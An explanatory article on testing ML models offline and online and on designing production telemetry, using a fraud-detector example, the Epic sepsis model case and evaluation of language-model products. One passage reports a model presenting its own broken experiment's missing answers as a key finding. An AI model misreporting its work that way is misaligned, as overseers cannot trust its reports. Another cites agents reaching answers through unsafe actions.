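# Offline and online testing of machine-learning models in production, and the telemetry used to judge them

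## The kinds of test and what each can show

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer learns from examples. It takes an input, such as the details of a card payment, and returns an output, such as the probability that the payment is fraudulent. Teams change their models often, and before each change they need to know whether the new model is better than the current one and whether switching is safe.

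Teams can test a model in two broad ways. An offline test scores the model on stored data and has no effect on users. An online test judges it on live traffic, whether or not its outputs reach users. Most teams need both. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, point out that stored data usually doesn't fully represent future data. An offline test also misses some problems of live operation, such as lost data and delayed calls between programs, and it can't measure business results such as how often people click.

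### The model inside the product

In a product, the model is almost always one component among many. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, describes an imaginary start-up that sells automatic transcription. The speech model is the core of the business, but the company also needs a website for uploads, a queue and storage for the audio files, a payment service and a way to monitor the whole system. The chapter *From Models to Systems* from the same textbook contrasts this with tax software, where a model that estimates a customer's risk of an audit is a small addition to a program that would work without it.

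The product around a model determines what happens when the model's output is wrong. *From Models to Systems* recommends treating every model as an unreliable function, one that will sometimes return something unexpected, and designing the rest of the product to cope. Its example is a toaster that uses a model to choose the toasting time. If ordinary code caps that time, a bad prediction can burn the toast but not start a kitchen fire. Similarly, a fraud detector only produces a score. Other code compares the score with a threshold and blocks the payment, or perhaps texts the cardholder to ask for confirmation. Two products could use the same detector and do very different amounts of harm with it, so the model team cannot fully judge a change without the product team, which builds the product and is responsible for it.

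A team building a product on a large language model may write prompts for a general-purpose model that an outside company trains and controls. It may also chain several prompts together with a search step. For such a team, a "new model" can be the supplier's latest version or just a reworded prompt. Both need testing because either can change what users get.

### Valid answers that are wrong

Ordinary software often fails visibly, as when a page does not load or a program stops with an error. Models can fail without any such sign. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, describes silent failures, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their quality falls.

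A model will return an output for almost any input of the right shape, so it can fail without reporting an error. Suppose that the feed that supplies a fraud detector with each card's country breaks, and the software fills the gap with "unknown". The detector still returns a probability for every payment, and no error appears in any log, but the probabilities are worse. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, warns that drift, a change over time in live inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes, also produces no error.

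Such losses can last for months. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, describes a data table at the Play app store that went six months without an update. Refreshing the table alone raised the install rate by 2%. The product had worked throughout, and the size of the loss became clear only after the refresh.

Good test scores do not rule out a fault of this sort. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports a case from a manager at an autonomous-vehicle company. Someone had swapped two variables in the training code, but training accuracy was still high, and a colleague caught the mistake only by reading the code out of curiosity.

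With language models, fluent text makes the problem harder to notice. Generated meeting minutes, for example, can read well but record a decision that nobody made. When a model also calls other programs over many steps, Naveed and colleagues warn that the final response may not show that the system took unnecessary steps or reached a correct answer through an unsafe action.

### The payment example

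The later sections use the same invented example. A fraud detector checks 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The old model, A, and the new model, B, each block 3,000 payments a day. Model A catches 1,400 of the frauds and model B catches 1,500.

Two measures describe the difference. Recall is the share of all frauds that the model catches:

- Model A: 1,400 ÷ 2,000 = 70%
- Model B: 1,500 ÷ 2,000 = 75%

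Precision is the share of blocked payments that really are fraudulent:

- Model A: 1,400 ÷ 3,000 = 46.7%
- Model B: 1,500 ÷ 3,000 = 50%

Model B is better than model A on both recall and precision. Low recall costs the bank money because fraud gets through, 600 cases a day under A and 500 under B. When precision is low, the bank also blocks honest customers' payments, 1,600 a day under A and 1,500 under B.

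Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model treats correctly, would hide most of this. It is 99.78% for A and 99.80% for B. A model that blocked nothing would also score 99.80%, since 998,000 of the million payments are honest. Accuracy is a poor measure when the event of interest is rare, so teams need recall and precision instead.

### What a team knows, and when

In the example, we know which payments were fraudulent, but a real team has to find out, and this causes much of the difficulty of online testing.

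Online testing relies on telemetry, the data that a live system records about its inputs, outputs, operation and users' reactions. Teams also use telemetry to find faults and train new models. Telemetry can show that the detector blocked a payment, but not, by itself, whether the detector was right. To judge that, the team needs the ground truth, or label, which is the correct answer or real outcome against which it checks a prediction. Stored test data normally comes with labels, but live inputs do not, and they include combinations that nobody anticipated. Felderer and Ramler (2021), in *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, argue that the problem of determining the correct output, which software testers call the oracle problem, therefore grows dramatically in live use.

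Labels also come late, and the time between a prediction and the arrival of its ground truth is called label delay. For example, a cardholder may not notice a fraudulent charge until they read their monthly statement. An engineer in finance told Shankar and colleagues that feedback always took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. With that delay, a team may not discover a problem with its model until two weeks after it starts.

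To get an earlier answer, teams use a proxy metric, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the outcome that matters. Zinkevich recommends starting with behaviour that the team can observe directly and trace to the system, such as whether a user clicked a link or downloaded an app, rather than using a model to infer whether the user is happy. For automatic meeting minutes, Kästner suggests counting how often users correct the text. This count is noisy because users may edit accurate minutes to add something that came up after the meeting, and may leave mistakes uncorrected. In the payment example, complaints from customers with blocked payments could reach the bank within minutes. The number of complaints would be a fair proxy for wrong blocks but would give no information about the frauds that got through.

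### Five tests compared

In an offline test of the payment detector, the team runs models A and B on past payments, for example from several months ago, for which most labels have arrived. The team can calculate both models' recall and precision the same day, but the results indicate current performance only if those months resemble the present.

Shadow deployment runs the new model on live inputs but uses only the old model's outputs. For example, model B scores every payment, but the system uses only model A's output to make decisions. The team soon sees whether B is fast and stable enough and how often it disagrees with A, but can't tell which model was right until the labels arrive. SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends the method for any production-level application, though it makes the deployment infrastructure more complex.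 Kästner also uses the term for running a model alongside a person, as when developers compare a self-driving system's proposed actions with the human driver's.

A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new model to catch faults before wider release. This limits the number of requests that fail. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running large online services, a faulty release makes 20% of the requests it handles fail. Releasing it to everyone produces an overall error rate of 20%, while releasing it to 5% of traffic produces a rate of 1%.

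An A/B experiment assigns users at random to the old or the new model and compares outcomes. A holiday or a wave of fraud should affect both groups about equally, so a difference larger than chance would explain is probably due to the model. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and the two use mostly the same machinery, but a team runs a canary mainly to learn whether a release is broken and an A/B experiment to learn whether it is an improvement. With 1% of traffic, model B would handle 10,000 payments a day, about 20 of them fraudulent. It would catch about 15 of those, and A would have caught about 14. One day's data would be enough to expose a crash but far too little to show that B detects fraud better.

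Live monitoring continuously measures a released model and its inputs, and sends alerts. By this point every payment goes through B and usually no group remains on A for comparison, so if fraud losses rise, the team has to work out whether the model or the world has changed.

How long a test must run depends on what it measures. Any of the live methods reveals a crash within minutes, but recall can't be measured until labels arrive. The pace of releases also limits how long a canary can run. Google notes that a team that releases daily and runs one canary at a time cannot let it last a week. Kästner reports that many practitioners suggest running A/B experiments for at least a week, which covers the weekly cycle of use and gives the novelty of a change some time to wear off.

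| Test | Uses real inputs? | Affects users? | Shows users' reactions? | Time to an answer | Cost of a fault in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Usually, but past ones | No | Not to the new model | Minutes to hours, once labels exist | Wasted work, or false confidence at the next stage |
| Shadow deployment | Yes, live | No, provided it does not slow the live system | Not to the new model | Hours for speed and stability; the label delay for accuracy | Extra computing and engineering time |
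| Canary release | Yes, live | Yes, often under 1% of them at first | Yes, from a few users | Minutes for a crash; hours or days for subtler faults | Harm to a small share of users until the team reverses the release |
| A/B experiment | Yes, live | Yes, often 0.5% to 10% of them on the new model | Yes, with a group for comparison | Often a week or more, plus any label delay | Harm to everyone on the new model, possibly for the whole experiment |
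| Live monitoring | Yes, live | Yes, everyone | Yes, usually with no group for comparison | Minutes for an outage; the label delay for accuracy | Harm to all users until someone notices and acts |

Tests on live users show how people react to a model, but they can also harm those people. Felderer and Ramler say that "testing in production" may be a contradiction in terms for safety-critical systems such as self-driving vehicles, where teams need clear strategies for removing defects before release or handling them properly afterwards. Even for a shopping site, it makes sense to start with the tests that can't harm users.

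The terms are less settled than they appear in the table. Zhang and colleagues use "online testing" for tests done after deployment, while Felderer and Ramler also include tests of a deployed component in a virtual environment. When a colleague says a model "passed online testing", it is therefore worth asking which kind of test they mean.

### Releasing in stages

Teams commonly run several of these tests in sequence. In 2021 and 2022, Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for live models, at companies ranging from fewer than 100 employees to more than 1,000. Ten described releasing a model to a growing share of users in stages and evaluating it again at each stage. An engineer at a large cloud-computing company said the model went to test machines, then to two further groups of machines, and only then to all users, so that "you catch problems before they've met customers".

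Organisations usually had one to four stages and used their own names for them, including test, dev, staging, canary, shadow and A/B. Engineers personally reviewed the results and supervised each promotion from one stage to the next, sometimes with the product team's agreement. Whose approval counts is disputed. The researchers had expected promotion to be automated, since retraining often was.

This was the practice in a small group whose first members came from the researchers' professional contacts, before products built on large language models became common. It was not technically necessary, since Kästner describes canary releases that software can run from start to finish, moving from under 1% of users to 5%, then 20%, then everyone, and reversing the release if the measurements get worse. Such automation needs a measure that responds quickly and that the team trusts. When labels take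 two weeks to arrive, the best available check may be a person looking at partial evidence.

Some organisations also added a testing stage before any customer was involved. At a financial technology company, staff could try a support chatbot in a closed "sandbox", where they posed as customers and typed offensive messages to see whether it would swear back.

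## Building an offline test set

An offline test needs a test set, a collection of past cases with known outcomes that neither model saw in training. For the payment detector, each case holds what the bank knew when the payment arrived, plus the label "fraud" or "honest". Most of the work is in choosing the cases and deciding what counts as a correct answer, since counting the frauds each model would have blocked is simple. Mistakes in those choices can easily introduce an error larger than a five-point difference between two models.

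### The decision and the label

The team should first write down the decision the product makes using the model's output. The bank either blocks a payment or lets it through, so the test should compare A and B at the thresholds the bank would use, which here are those at which each model blocks 3,000 payments a day. A measure that averages over all thresholds may favour a model that is better only at thresholds the bank never uses.

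Mature teams in the interviews by Shankar and colleagues agreed on a product metric, such as click-through rate, with product managers, analysts or customers before the first release. Teams usually can't calculate such a metric from stored data, so an offline test needs a substitute, such as the total value of the frauds caught. Finding one is often hard. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which combines 50 studies of practitioners, lists vague problem statements among the common difficulties because they make it hard to connect business goals to performance metrics.

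The label needs a definition too. "Fraud" could mean that a cardholder complained, that the bank refunded the money or that an investigator confirmed a theft, and each definition gives a somewhat different test set. Payments that the old model blocked may have no outcome to label. When people supply the labels, they often disagree. One company that Shankar and colleagues describe outsourced most of its labelling and kept an in-house team of experts to check and correct the labels.

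### Splitting by time and by user

Shuffling all the data and holding some back is the simplest way to make a test set, but for payments it makes the model look better than it is. Suppose a gang used 50 stolen cards at one online shop in March. A random split puts some of those payments in the training data and the rest in the test set, so the model can score well by recognising the shop. In live use, it would have to detect fraud by the next gang, at a different shop.

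A split by time avoids this. The team might train on payments up to the end of June and test on payments from August. It should also train only on labels that had arrived by the end of June, because a model trained on 30 June could not have learned from a June fraud that the cardholder reported in August.

A split by user keeps all of one card's payments on the same side, so the model can't score well by memorizing particular cards. If most live payments come from cards already in the training data, a split by time alone matches live use better, and the team can report results for new cards separately. If the bank is about to launch in another country, nearly every card there will be new, and the team should split by user as well as by time.

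### Leakage

Leakage means that a model's test inputs include information it would not have when making a live prediction. For example, the bank's customer database may have an account status field. If the bank freezes accounts after fraud, a copy of the database made months later will show "frozen" beside many of the fraudulent payments. A model that uses this field will look almost perfect offline, but the field will still read "active" when a live payment arrives.

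To check for leakage, the team can find out when the system wrote each input's value, and rebuild each case from the records as they stood at the time of the payment. It can also remove inputs one at a time and look more closely at any input whose removal makes the score drop sharply. A related fault is training-serving skew, where the live system calculates an input differently from the training code. Nahar and colleagues report that this is common and that many teams lack the tools to detect it.

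### The Epic sepsis model

A well-documented failure of offline testing involved a model that scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the AUROC of its sepsis model, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

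Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They reported an AUROC of only 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model's recall was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%, so about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues repeat the recall and precision figures in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024).

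Part of the gap came from how Epic labeled sepsis cases. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Another part came from leakage of an unusual kind. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the model on 77,582 hospital stays in three ways:

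| Predictions included | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before those signs appeared, when a warning would have been most useful, the model did no better than chance. Every input was available when the model ran, so checking when the system wrote each value would not have exposed the problem. The team also has to check whether an input already reflects the judgement the model is supposed to improve.

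Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits that took place after each system had switched it on. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, clearly better than the first version's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites, but at a recall of 60% its precision was still only 13% to 26%. The score threshold that gave this recall was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

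On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the Michigan site, and counting them as misses would reduce recall there from 60% to about 42%. Precision also depends heavily on whether it is calculated per visit or per score. At Michigan, 13% of the visits that the model flagged involved sepsis, but only about 2% of individual scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. A nurse who receives repeated alerts may care more about the second figure.

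Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution test the model on its own patients.

### Weighting cases to match live traffic

Frauds are so rare that a team usually keeps all of them and only a sample of the honest payments. This makes a model's precision look higher than it is. Suppose the team keeps all 2,000 of one day's frauds and one in every 100 honest payments, or 9,980 of them. Model B blocks 1,500 of the frauds and, if the sample is typical, 15 of the honest payments, so its precision on the test set is 1,500 ÷ 1,515, or 99%. Those 15 represent 1,500 honest payments in the full day's data, so the true precision is 1,500 ÷ 3,000, or 50%.

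To correct this, the team gives each case a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Each honest payment then counts 100 times:

precision = 1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 15 × 100) = 50%

Recall needs no correction because it involves only frauds.

The corrected figure is still rough because it depends on only 15 payments. If the sample had included 10 wrongly blocked payments, the estimate would have been 60%, and with 20 it would have been 43%. It is better to keep every payment that either model would block, with a weight of 1, and sample only from the rest.

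Weights can also correct for a change in the mix of traffic. If online payments are 40% of the test set but 60% of today's traffic, each online payment gets a weight of 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and each other payment gets 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. This assumes that online payments themselves have stayed much the same. Weighting can't correct for a new kind of fraud that appeared after the team collected the data.

### Subgroups and the pass mark

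An overall gain can hide a loss for some users. Imagine that 1,600 of the 2,000 frauds are online and 400 happen at cash machines:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Online frauds caught | 1,100 of 1,600 (69%) | 1,240 of 1,600 (78%) |
| Cash-machine frauds caught | 300 of 400 (75%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| All frauds caught | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) |

Model B is better overall but worse at cash machines. If older customers use cash machines more, switching to model B shifts losses onto them. The team should therefore choose the important subgroups in advance and report results for each. Wong and colleagues did this for the second sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They gave each group's sepsis rate next to its AUROC, because an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing how common the condition is.

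The team should also set its pass mark before it sees any results. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, distinguish a metric, which produces a number, from a criterion, which is the value that counts as good enough. Choosing a criterion is a judgement about what matters, so the product team should be involved. For the detector, the pass mark might have three parts:

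- B's recall is higher than A's by more than chance would explain.
- B's precision is no more than one point lower.
- Recall does not fall by more than three points for any chosen subgroup.

The second and third are guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the main metric improves. In the cash-machine example, B would fail. A team that had not written down these guardrails might use the five-point gain to justify ignoring the cash-machine results.

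### How many cases are enough

Suppose that the test set contains 200 known frauds. A catches 140 of them and B catches 150, so B's recall is five points higher. Another 200 frauds would have given a somewhat different gap, and the standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If the team tested A and B on separate sets of n frauds each, the standard error of the difference would be:

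SE = √[(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)) ÷ n]

Here pA and pB are the two recalls, 0.70 and 0.75. With n = 200, the standard error is √(0.3975 ÷ 200) = 0.045, or 4.5 points, so B's 5-point gain is about 1.1 standard errors. Researchers conventionally look for a gap of about two standard errors, which chance alone would exceed in only one comparison in 20. With 2,000 frauds, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the same gain is about 3.5 standard errors, which is convincing.

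The number of frauds matters here, not the number of payments. A random sample of 100,000 payments would contain only about 200 frauds.

The team can learn more from the same 200 frauds by comparing the models case by case:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A catches** | 123 | 17 | 140 |
| **A misses** | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| **Total** | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The two models treat 156 of the frauds alike, and these give no information about which is better. On the other 44 they disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for this kind of table, compares the two counts:

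z = (b − a) ÷ √(a + b) = (27 − 17) ÷ √44 ≈ 1.5

Here a is the number of frauds that only A caught, b is the number that only B caught, and z is again measured in standard errors. The evidence is stronger than in the first calculation because both models were tested on the same easy and hard cases, but z is still below two.

The paired test has an even larger advantage when the models are similar, as they often are after a small change. If A and B had disagreed on only 14 frauds, with B detecting 12 and A detecting 2, the gain would still be five points but z would be 2.7.

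To have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gain, the team would need about 1,250 frauds for each model if the models are tested on separate sets, or about 690 in a paired test with the rate of disagreement shown in the table. Each subgroup needs its own sample-size calculation. With 20 frauds from one region, the standard error of a single model's recall is about 10 points, so the team could miss a serious problem there.

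These formulas also assume that each fraud is independent of the others. If one gang committed 50 of the 200 frauds, the test set holds less information than its size suggests. One remedy is the bootstrap, in which a program makes many artificial test sets by drawing cases at random, with repetition, from the original set, and records how much the result varies between them. To allow for gangs, the program should draw all of a gang's payments together rather than one at a time.

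### Feeding live failures back into the test set

Test sets become outdated. Ten of the 18 engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed described analysing live failures and updating their test data to prevent similar failures. One said that academic researchers usually evaluate against fixed data, but "most industry methods change their datasets".

The updates were meant to keep the test set in line with live data as the inputs and the team's knowledge of the problem changed. They were also meant to address groups for which the model did badly, such as minority groups with low accuracy. Teams often overlook these groups or discover them only after release.

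The engineers found such cases in different ways. One sorted test cases by the model's errors and built a separate set for each type of case the model handled poorly. Another company put every failed prediction into a queue, which three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected more examples of the same kind and added them to the test set. Companies with high-stakes products such as autonomous vehicles had dedicated teams for this work, and these teams often created artificial data that resembled the live failures.

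Adding a model's past failures to the test set biases comparisons against that model. If the team tests both models on the 60 frauds that A missed, A scores 0% by construction, while B catches 27 and scores 45%. On the 50 frauds that B missed, B scores 0% and A scores 34%. The team should keep the failures in a separate set to check that old problems have not returned, and use a random sample of recent traffic to estimate overall performance.

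Repeated use of the same test set also raises the chance of accepting a version that is no better. Suppose a team tries 20 new versions, none of them really better than A, and accepts any that beats A by two standard errors. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the tries were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers keep the changes that improve the score, and some of those changes help only on the cases in the test set.

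Teams usually guard against overfitting to the test set by keeping two sets, one to use freely during development and another reserved for the final decision. They should record how often they check results on the second set and periodically replace it with newer data, which also helps it reflect drift in production data.

### Test sets for language-model products

A team that builds on an outside company's language model has reason to build its own test set rather than choose a model by its published benchmark scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

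An index can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two slightly earlier models, giving GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. The overall figure would mislead a team that wants a coding assistant.

Epoch's tests are small. An October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so small gaps between models mean little. The tests are still more relevant to Epoch than a benchmark of exam questions would be, but another organisation's tasks could produce different results.

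#### Graded examples

A meeting summary can be good in many ways, unlike a fraud label, which is either right or wrong. Teams therefore write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, for each example or type of example. For a meeting summary, the rubric might require that it include every decision, put the right name beside each task and add nothing that was not said.

An average rubric score can hide serious mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in Epoch's October round, the two leading models met 65% of the rubric points on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs from a human employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A mistake like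 that ruins a report even if the report meets most of the rubric, so the team should mark some points as essential and fail any answer that misses one.

The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. Running each example several times and averaging the results helps, but five runs of 200 examples still count as 200 cases, not 1,000, when calculating the standard error.

#### Model judges

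Grading by hand is slow, so many teams have a second language model, called the judge, grade the answers against the rubric. Teams can then grade thousands of examples after every prompt change. Van der Maden and colleagues warn that judges may have systematic biases, and that somebody then has to validate the judge.

To check a judge, people grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its grades. The rate of agreement can mislead in the same way as accuracy did for the fraud detector. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. The team should instead calculate two rates, the share of good answers that the judge passes (s) and the share of bad answers that it passes (f). If the judge passes a share q of all answers, then:

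estimated share of good answers = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

For example, if the judge passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad ones and 78% of all answers, the estimated share of good answers is (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 80%. The sample needs plenty of bad answers, because with only 40 the 30% figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The team should also measure the pass rates for good and bad answers separately for the old and new models. If the judge is biased toward long answers, it will favour whichever model writes more, and a single correction can't remove that bias.

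Human grades can also be inconsistent, because people interpret words such as "relevant" differently and their standards can shift as they read more answers. At least two people should grade part of the sample independently. If they often disagree, the rubric is probably too vague, and no judge can be reliable until the team improves it. Some qualities may never fit a rubric well. Van der Maden and colleagues mention a Google team that found ordinary rating scales inadequate for judging whether AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, partly because humour depends so much on context.

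#### Examples from real users

Invented examples tend to be cleaner than real requests, or difficult in unrealistic ways. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote from scratch. Reviewers then used language models to make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from actual work.

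A team with a live product can instead sample its own traffic, if it has the right to use that data. The team removes personal details from a stored conversation, cuts the conversation off just before one of the assistant's replies and has the new model write that reply. A person or a judge then grades it. The inputs are realistic because they include the typing errors, missing context and changes of subject that a test author would leave out.

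The method works best for one reply at a time. Everything the user wrote after the cut was a response to the old model, so the team can't use it to test how the conversation would have continued with the new one. If the assistant calls other programs, the team also needs saved copies of their results or a realistic substitute. A random sample of conversations gives most weight to the heaviest users, and it contains few of the kinds of request that people gave up on because the old model handled them badly. Rare but dangerous cases may not appear at all. One product in the study by van der Maden and colleagues transcribes clinical conversations, where an error could reverse a diagnosis. A team with a product like that should write such cases by hand and test them every time.

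Even a good test set may not show what to fix. The 19 practitioners in that study often had evaluation results but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search step or the model. A support chatbot might give a wrong refund period because the search step returned an outdated policy, or because the model misread the correct one. If each test case includes the passages the search step returned, the team can grade the search and the answer separately. For cases from real traffic, this is possible only if the live system recorded those passages at the time.

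## Deciding what the live system records

A live system keeps only the data that its developers chose to record. If the payment detector's log leaves out the model version, for example, the team can't tell which model missed a fraud. Developers therefore have to choose most of the telemetry before release, when they don't yet know what will go wrong. *Planning for Operations*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, warns that moving an already running product to infrastructure that records such data may take substantial work.

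### From a concern to a measure

Kästner's university lecture *Quality Assessment in Production* divides the design of telemetry into three steps. The team names the quality it cares about, describes the data it will collect, and defines how to calculate the quality from that data. A team that starts with the quality is less likely to just record whatever is easiest. Google's *Measuring success* gives the example of a team that writes code to track click-through rates when revenue from recommendations matters more.

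The table applies the three steps to the payment detector and to a transcription tool whose users can correct its text.

| Step | Payment detector | Transcription tool |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of concern | Recall: the share of frauds that the detector blocks | The share of words that the tool gets wrong |
| Data to collect | Each payment's identifier, score and decision; cardholders' replies about blocked payments; later fraud reports | The tool's transcript, the user's final version, and whether the user opened the editor |
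| Calculation | Blocked frauds ÷ (blocked frauds + reported frauds that got through), for payments at least 60 days old | Words the user changed ÷ words in the transcript |

The 60 days matter because the bank learns about blocked and missed frauds at different times. A blocked payment never reaches the cardholder's statement, so the bank has to ask about it, perhaps by text message, and may get a reply within minutes. For a payment that went through, the bank has to wait for someone to report it. Suppose the bank calculates model A's recall for one day's payments two weeks later, when cardholders have confirmed all 1,400 blocked frauds but reported only 300 of the 600 that A missed. Recall will appear to be 1,400 ÷ 1,700, or 82%, and will fall towards its true value of 70% as more reports arrive. If the team compares last week's payments under B with last year's under A, B will look better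 partly because its missed frauds are newer, so the team should compare only payments of the same age.

The transcription measure has a different weakness, which is that customers may leave errors uncorrected. Suppose there are 1,000 transcripts of 5,000 words each, and customers edit 400 of them, changing 200 words in each. They have changed 4% of the words in the edited transcripts and 1.6% of the words overall, but neither figure is the error rate. An unedited transcript may be accurate, or the customer may have needed only a rough version, or the text may have been so bad that the customer gave up. To estimate the error rate, the team can pay people to listen to a sample of the recordings and mark every mistake. If 6% of all words are wrong, customers are correcting only about a quarter of the errors.

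The design of the editor also affects which errors customers correct. In Kästner's example, the editor highlights words that the model transcribed with low confidence. This helps customers, but they may then overlook mistakes made with high confidence. Such mistakes can be serious. In the textbook's story of a transcription start-up, a customer complains about the tool's high-confidence errors in medical diagnoses.

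The number of edits is an inaccurate proxy for model quality, but it is worth recording because its trend can still be informative. If the share of changed words rises from 1.6% to 2.4% the day after a release, and neither the editor nor the mix of customers has changed, the new model is probably worse.

### What each kind of telemetry is for

Naveed and colleagues list eleven kinds of data that teams use to monitor models, ranging from raw inputs to business transactions. The main kinds look like this for the payment detector:

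| Telemetry | Payment example | What the team can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and features (values calculated from raw data for the model) | Amount, country, time since the card's last payment | Whether live data is complete and resembles the test data |
| Outputs and confidence | Fraud score and decision | Whether the model's behaviour has changed |
| Versions | Version of the model, the threshold and the code that prepares inputs | Which change came just before a fault |
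| Latency (response time), errors and cost | Milliseconds per score, failed calls, computing bill | Whether the system is fast, stable and affordable |
| Explicit feedback | Complaints, and replies such as "yes, that was me" | What the people who respond think |
| Implicit feedback | The customer tries again, or pays with another card | How people react when nobody asks them |
| Delayed outcomes | Fraud reports and refunds | Whether the decision was right |
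| Samples labelled by people | An investigator's findings on 300 payments | How often the model is right, including in cases that nobody reported |
| Product results | Fraud losses, closed accounts | Whether the product serves its purpose |

The system should record inputs exactly as the model received them. Building the next test set from this log avoids leakage from database fields that change later, such as account status. The team can also check for training-serving skew by running the training code on the same payments and comparing the results with the logged values.

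Logging the score is better than logging only the decision, because the team can then estimate how many more frauds the detector would have caught at a lower threshold, and how many more honest payments it would have blocked. Scores are also available immediately, so they can give an early sign of trouble. If A suddenly blocks 4,000 payments a day instead of 3,000, the cause could be a wave of fraud or a broken input. Naveed and colleagues caution that a shift in predictions does not by itself show that a model has got worse.

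Recording version numbers is simple, but teams can easily forget to do it. If model A blocks a payment on Monday, model B replaces it on Tuesday, and the customer complains on Wednesday, a team that sorts complaints by date will wrongly blame B. The threshold and the code that prepares inputs should have version numbers too, because changing either can alter the decision.

Operational data such as latency is often easy to collect. *Planning for Operations* notes that many software libraries that handle calls between programs already record how often each call happens and how long it takes. For a spam filter on a blogging site, the chapter suggests adding one log entry per comment with the analysis time and predicted spam score.

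Evidence about correctness usually takes more work. In *Testing in Production*, Wu and Kästner (2024) rank the main ways to get it by effort, from labelling by people, which takes the most, to waiting for the real outcome, which takes the least. Waiting works well when the outcome becomes known by itself. For example, a company can check a ride's predicted arrival time as soon as the car arrives (Arize, *ML Troubleshooting Is Too Hard Today*).

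Precision is much easier to estimate than recall when people label the payments. If an investigator checks 300 of the payments that A blocked and finds that 140 were fraudulent, the estimated precision is 46.7%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. But only about six in every 10,000 payments that A lets through are fraudulent, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain one fraud or none. To find the frauds that A misses, the bank has to rely on cardholders' reports or have investigators concentrate on payments that scored just below the threshold.

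Product results are closest to what the organisation wants, but they have many causes and often change slowly. The blogging site could track how many authors renew their paid plans. A drop might be due to the spam filter, a price rise or a new competitor, and the team would need the other telemetry to tell which.

### Traces of language-model agents

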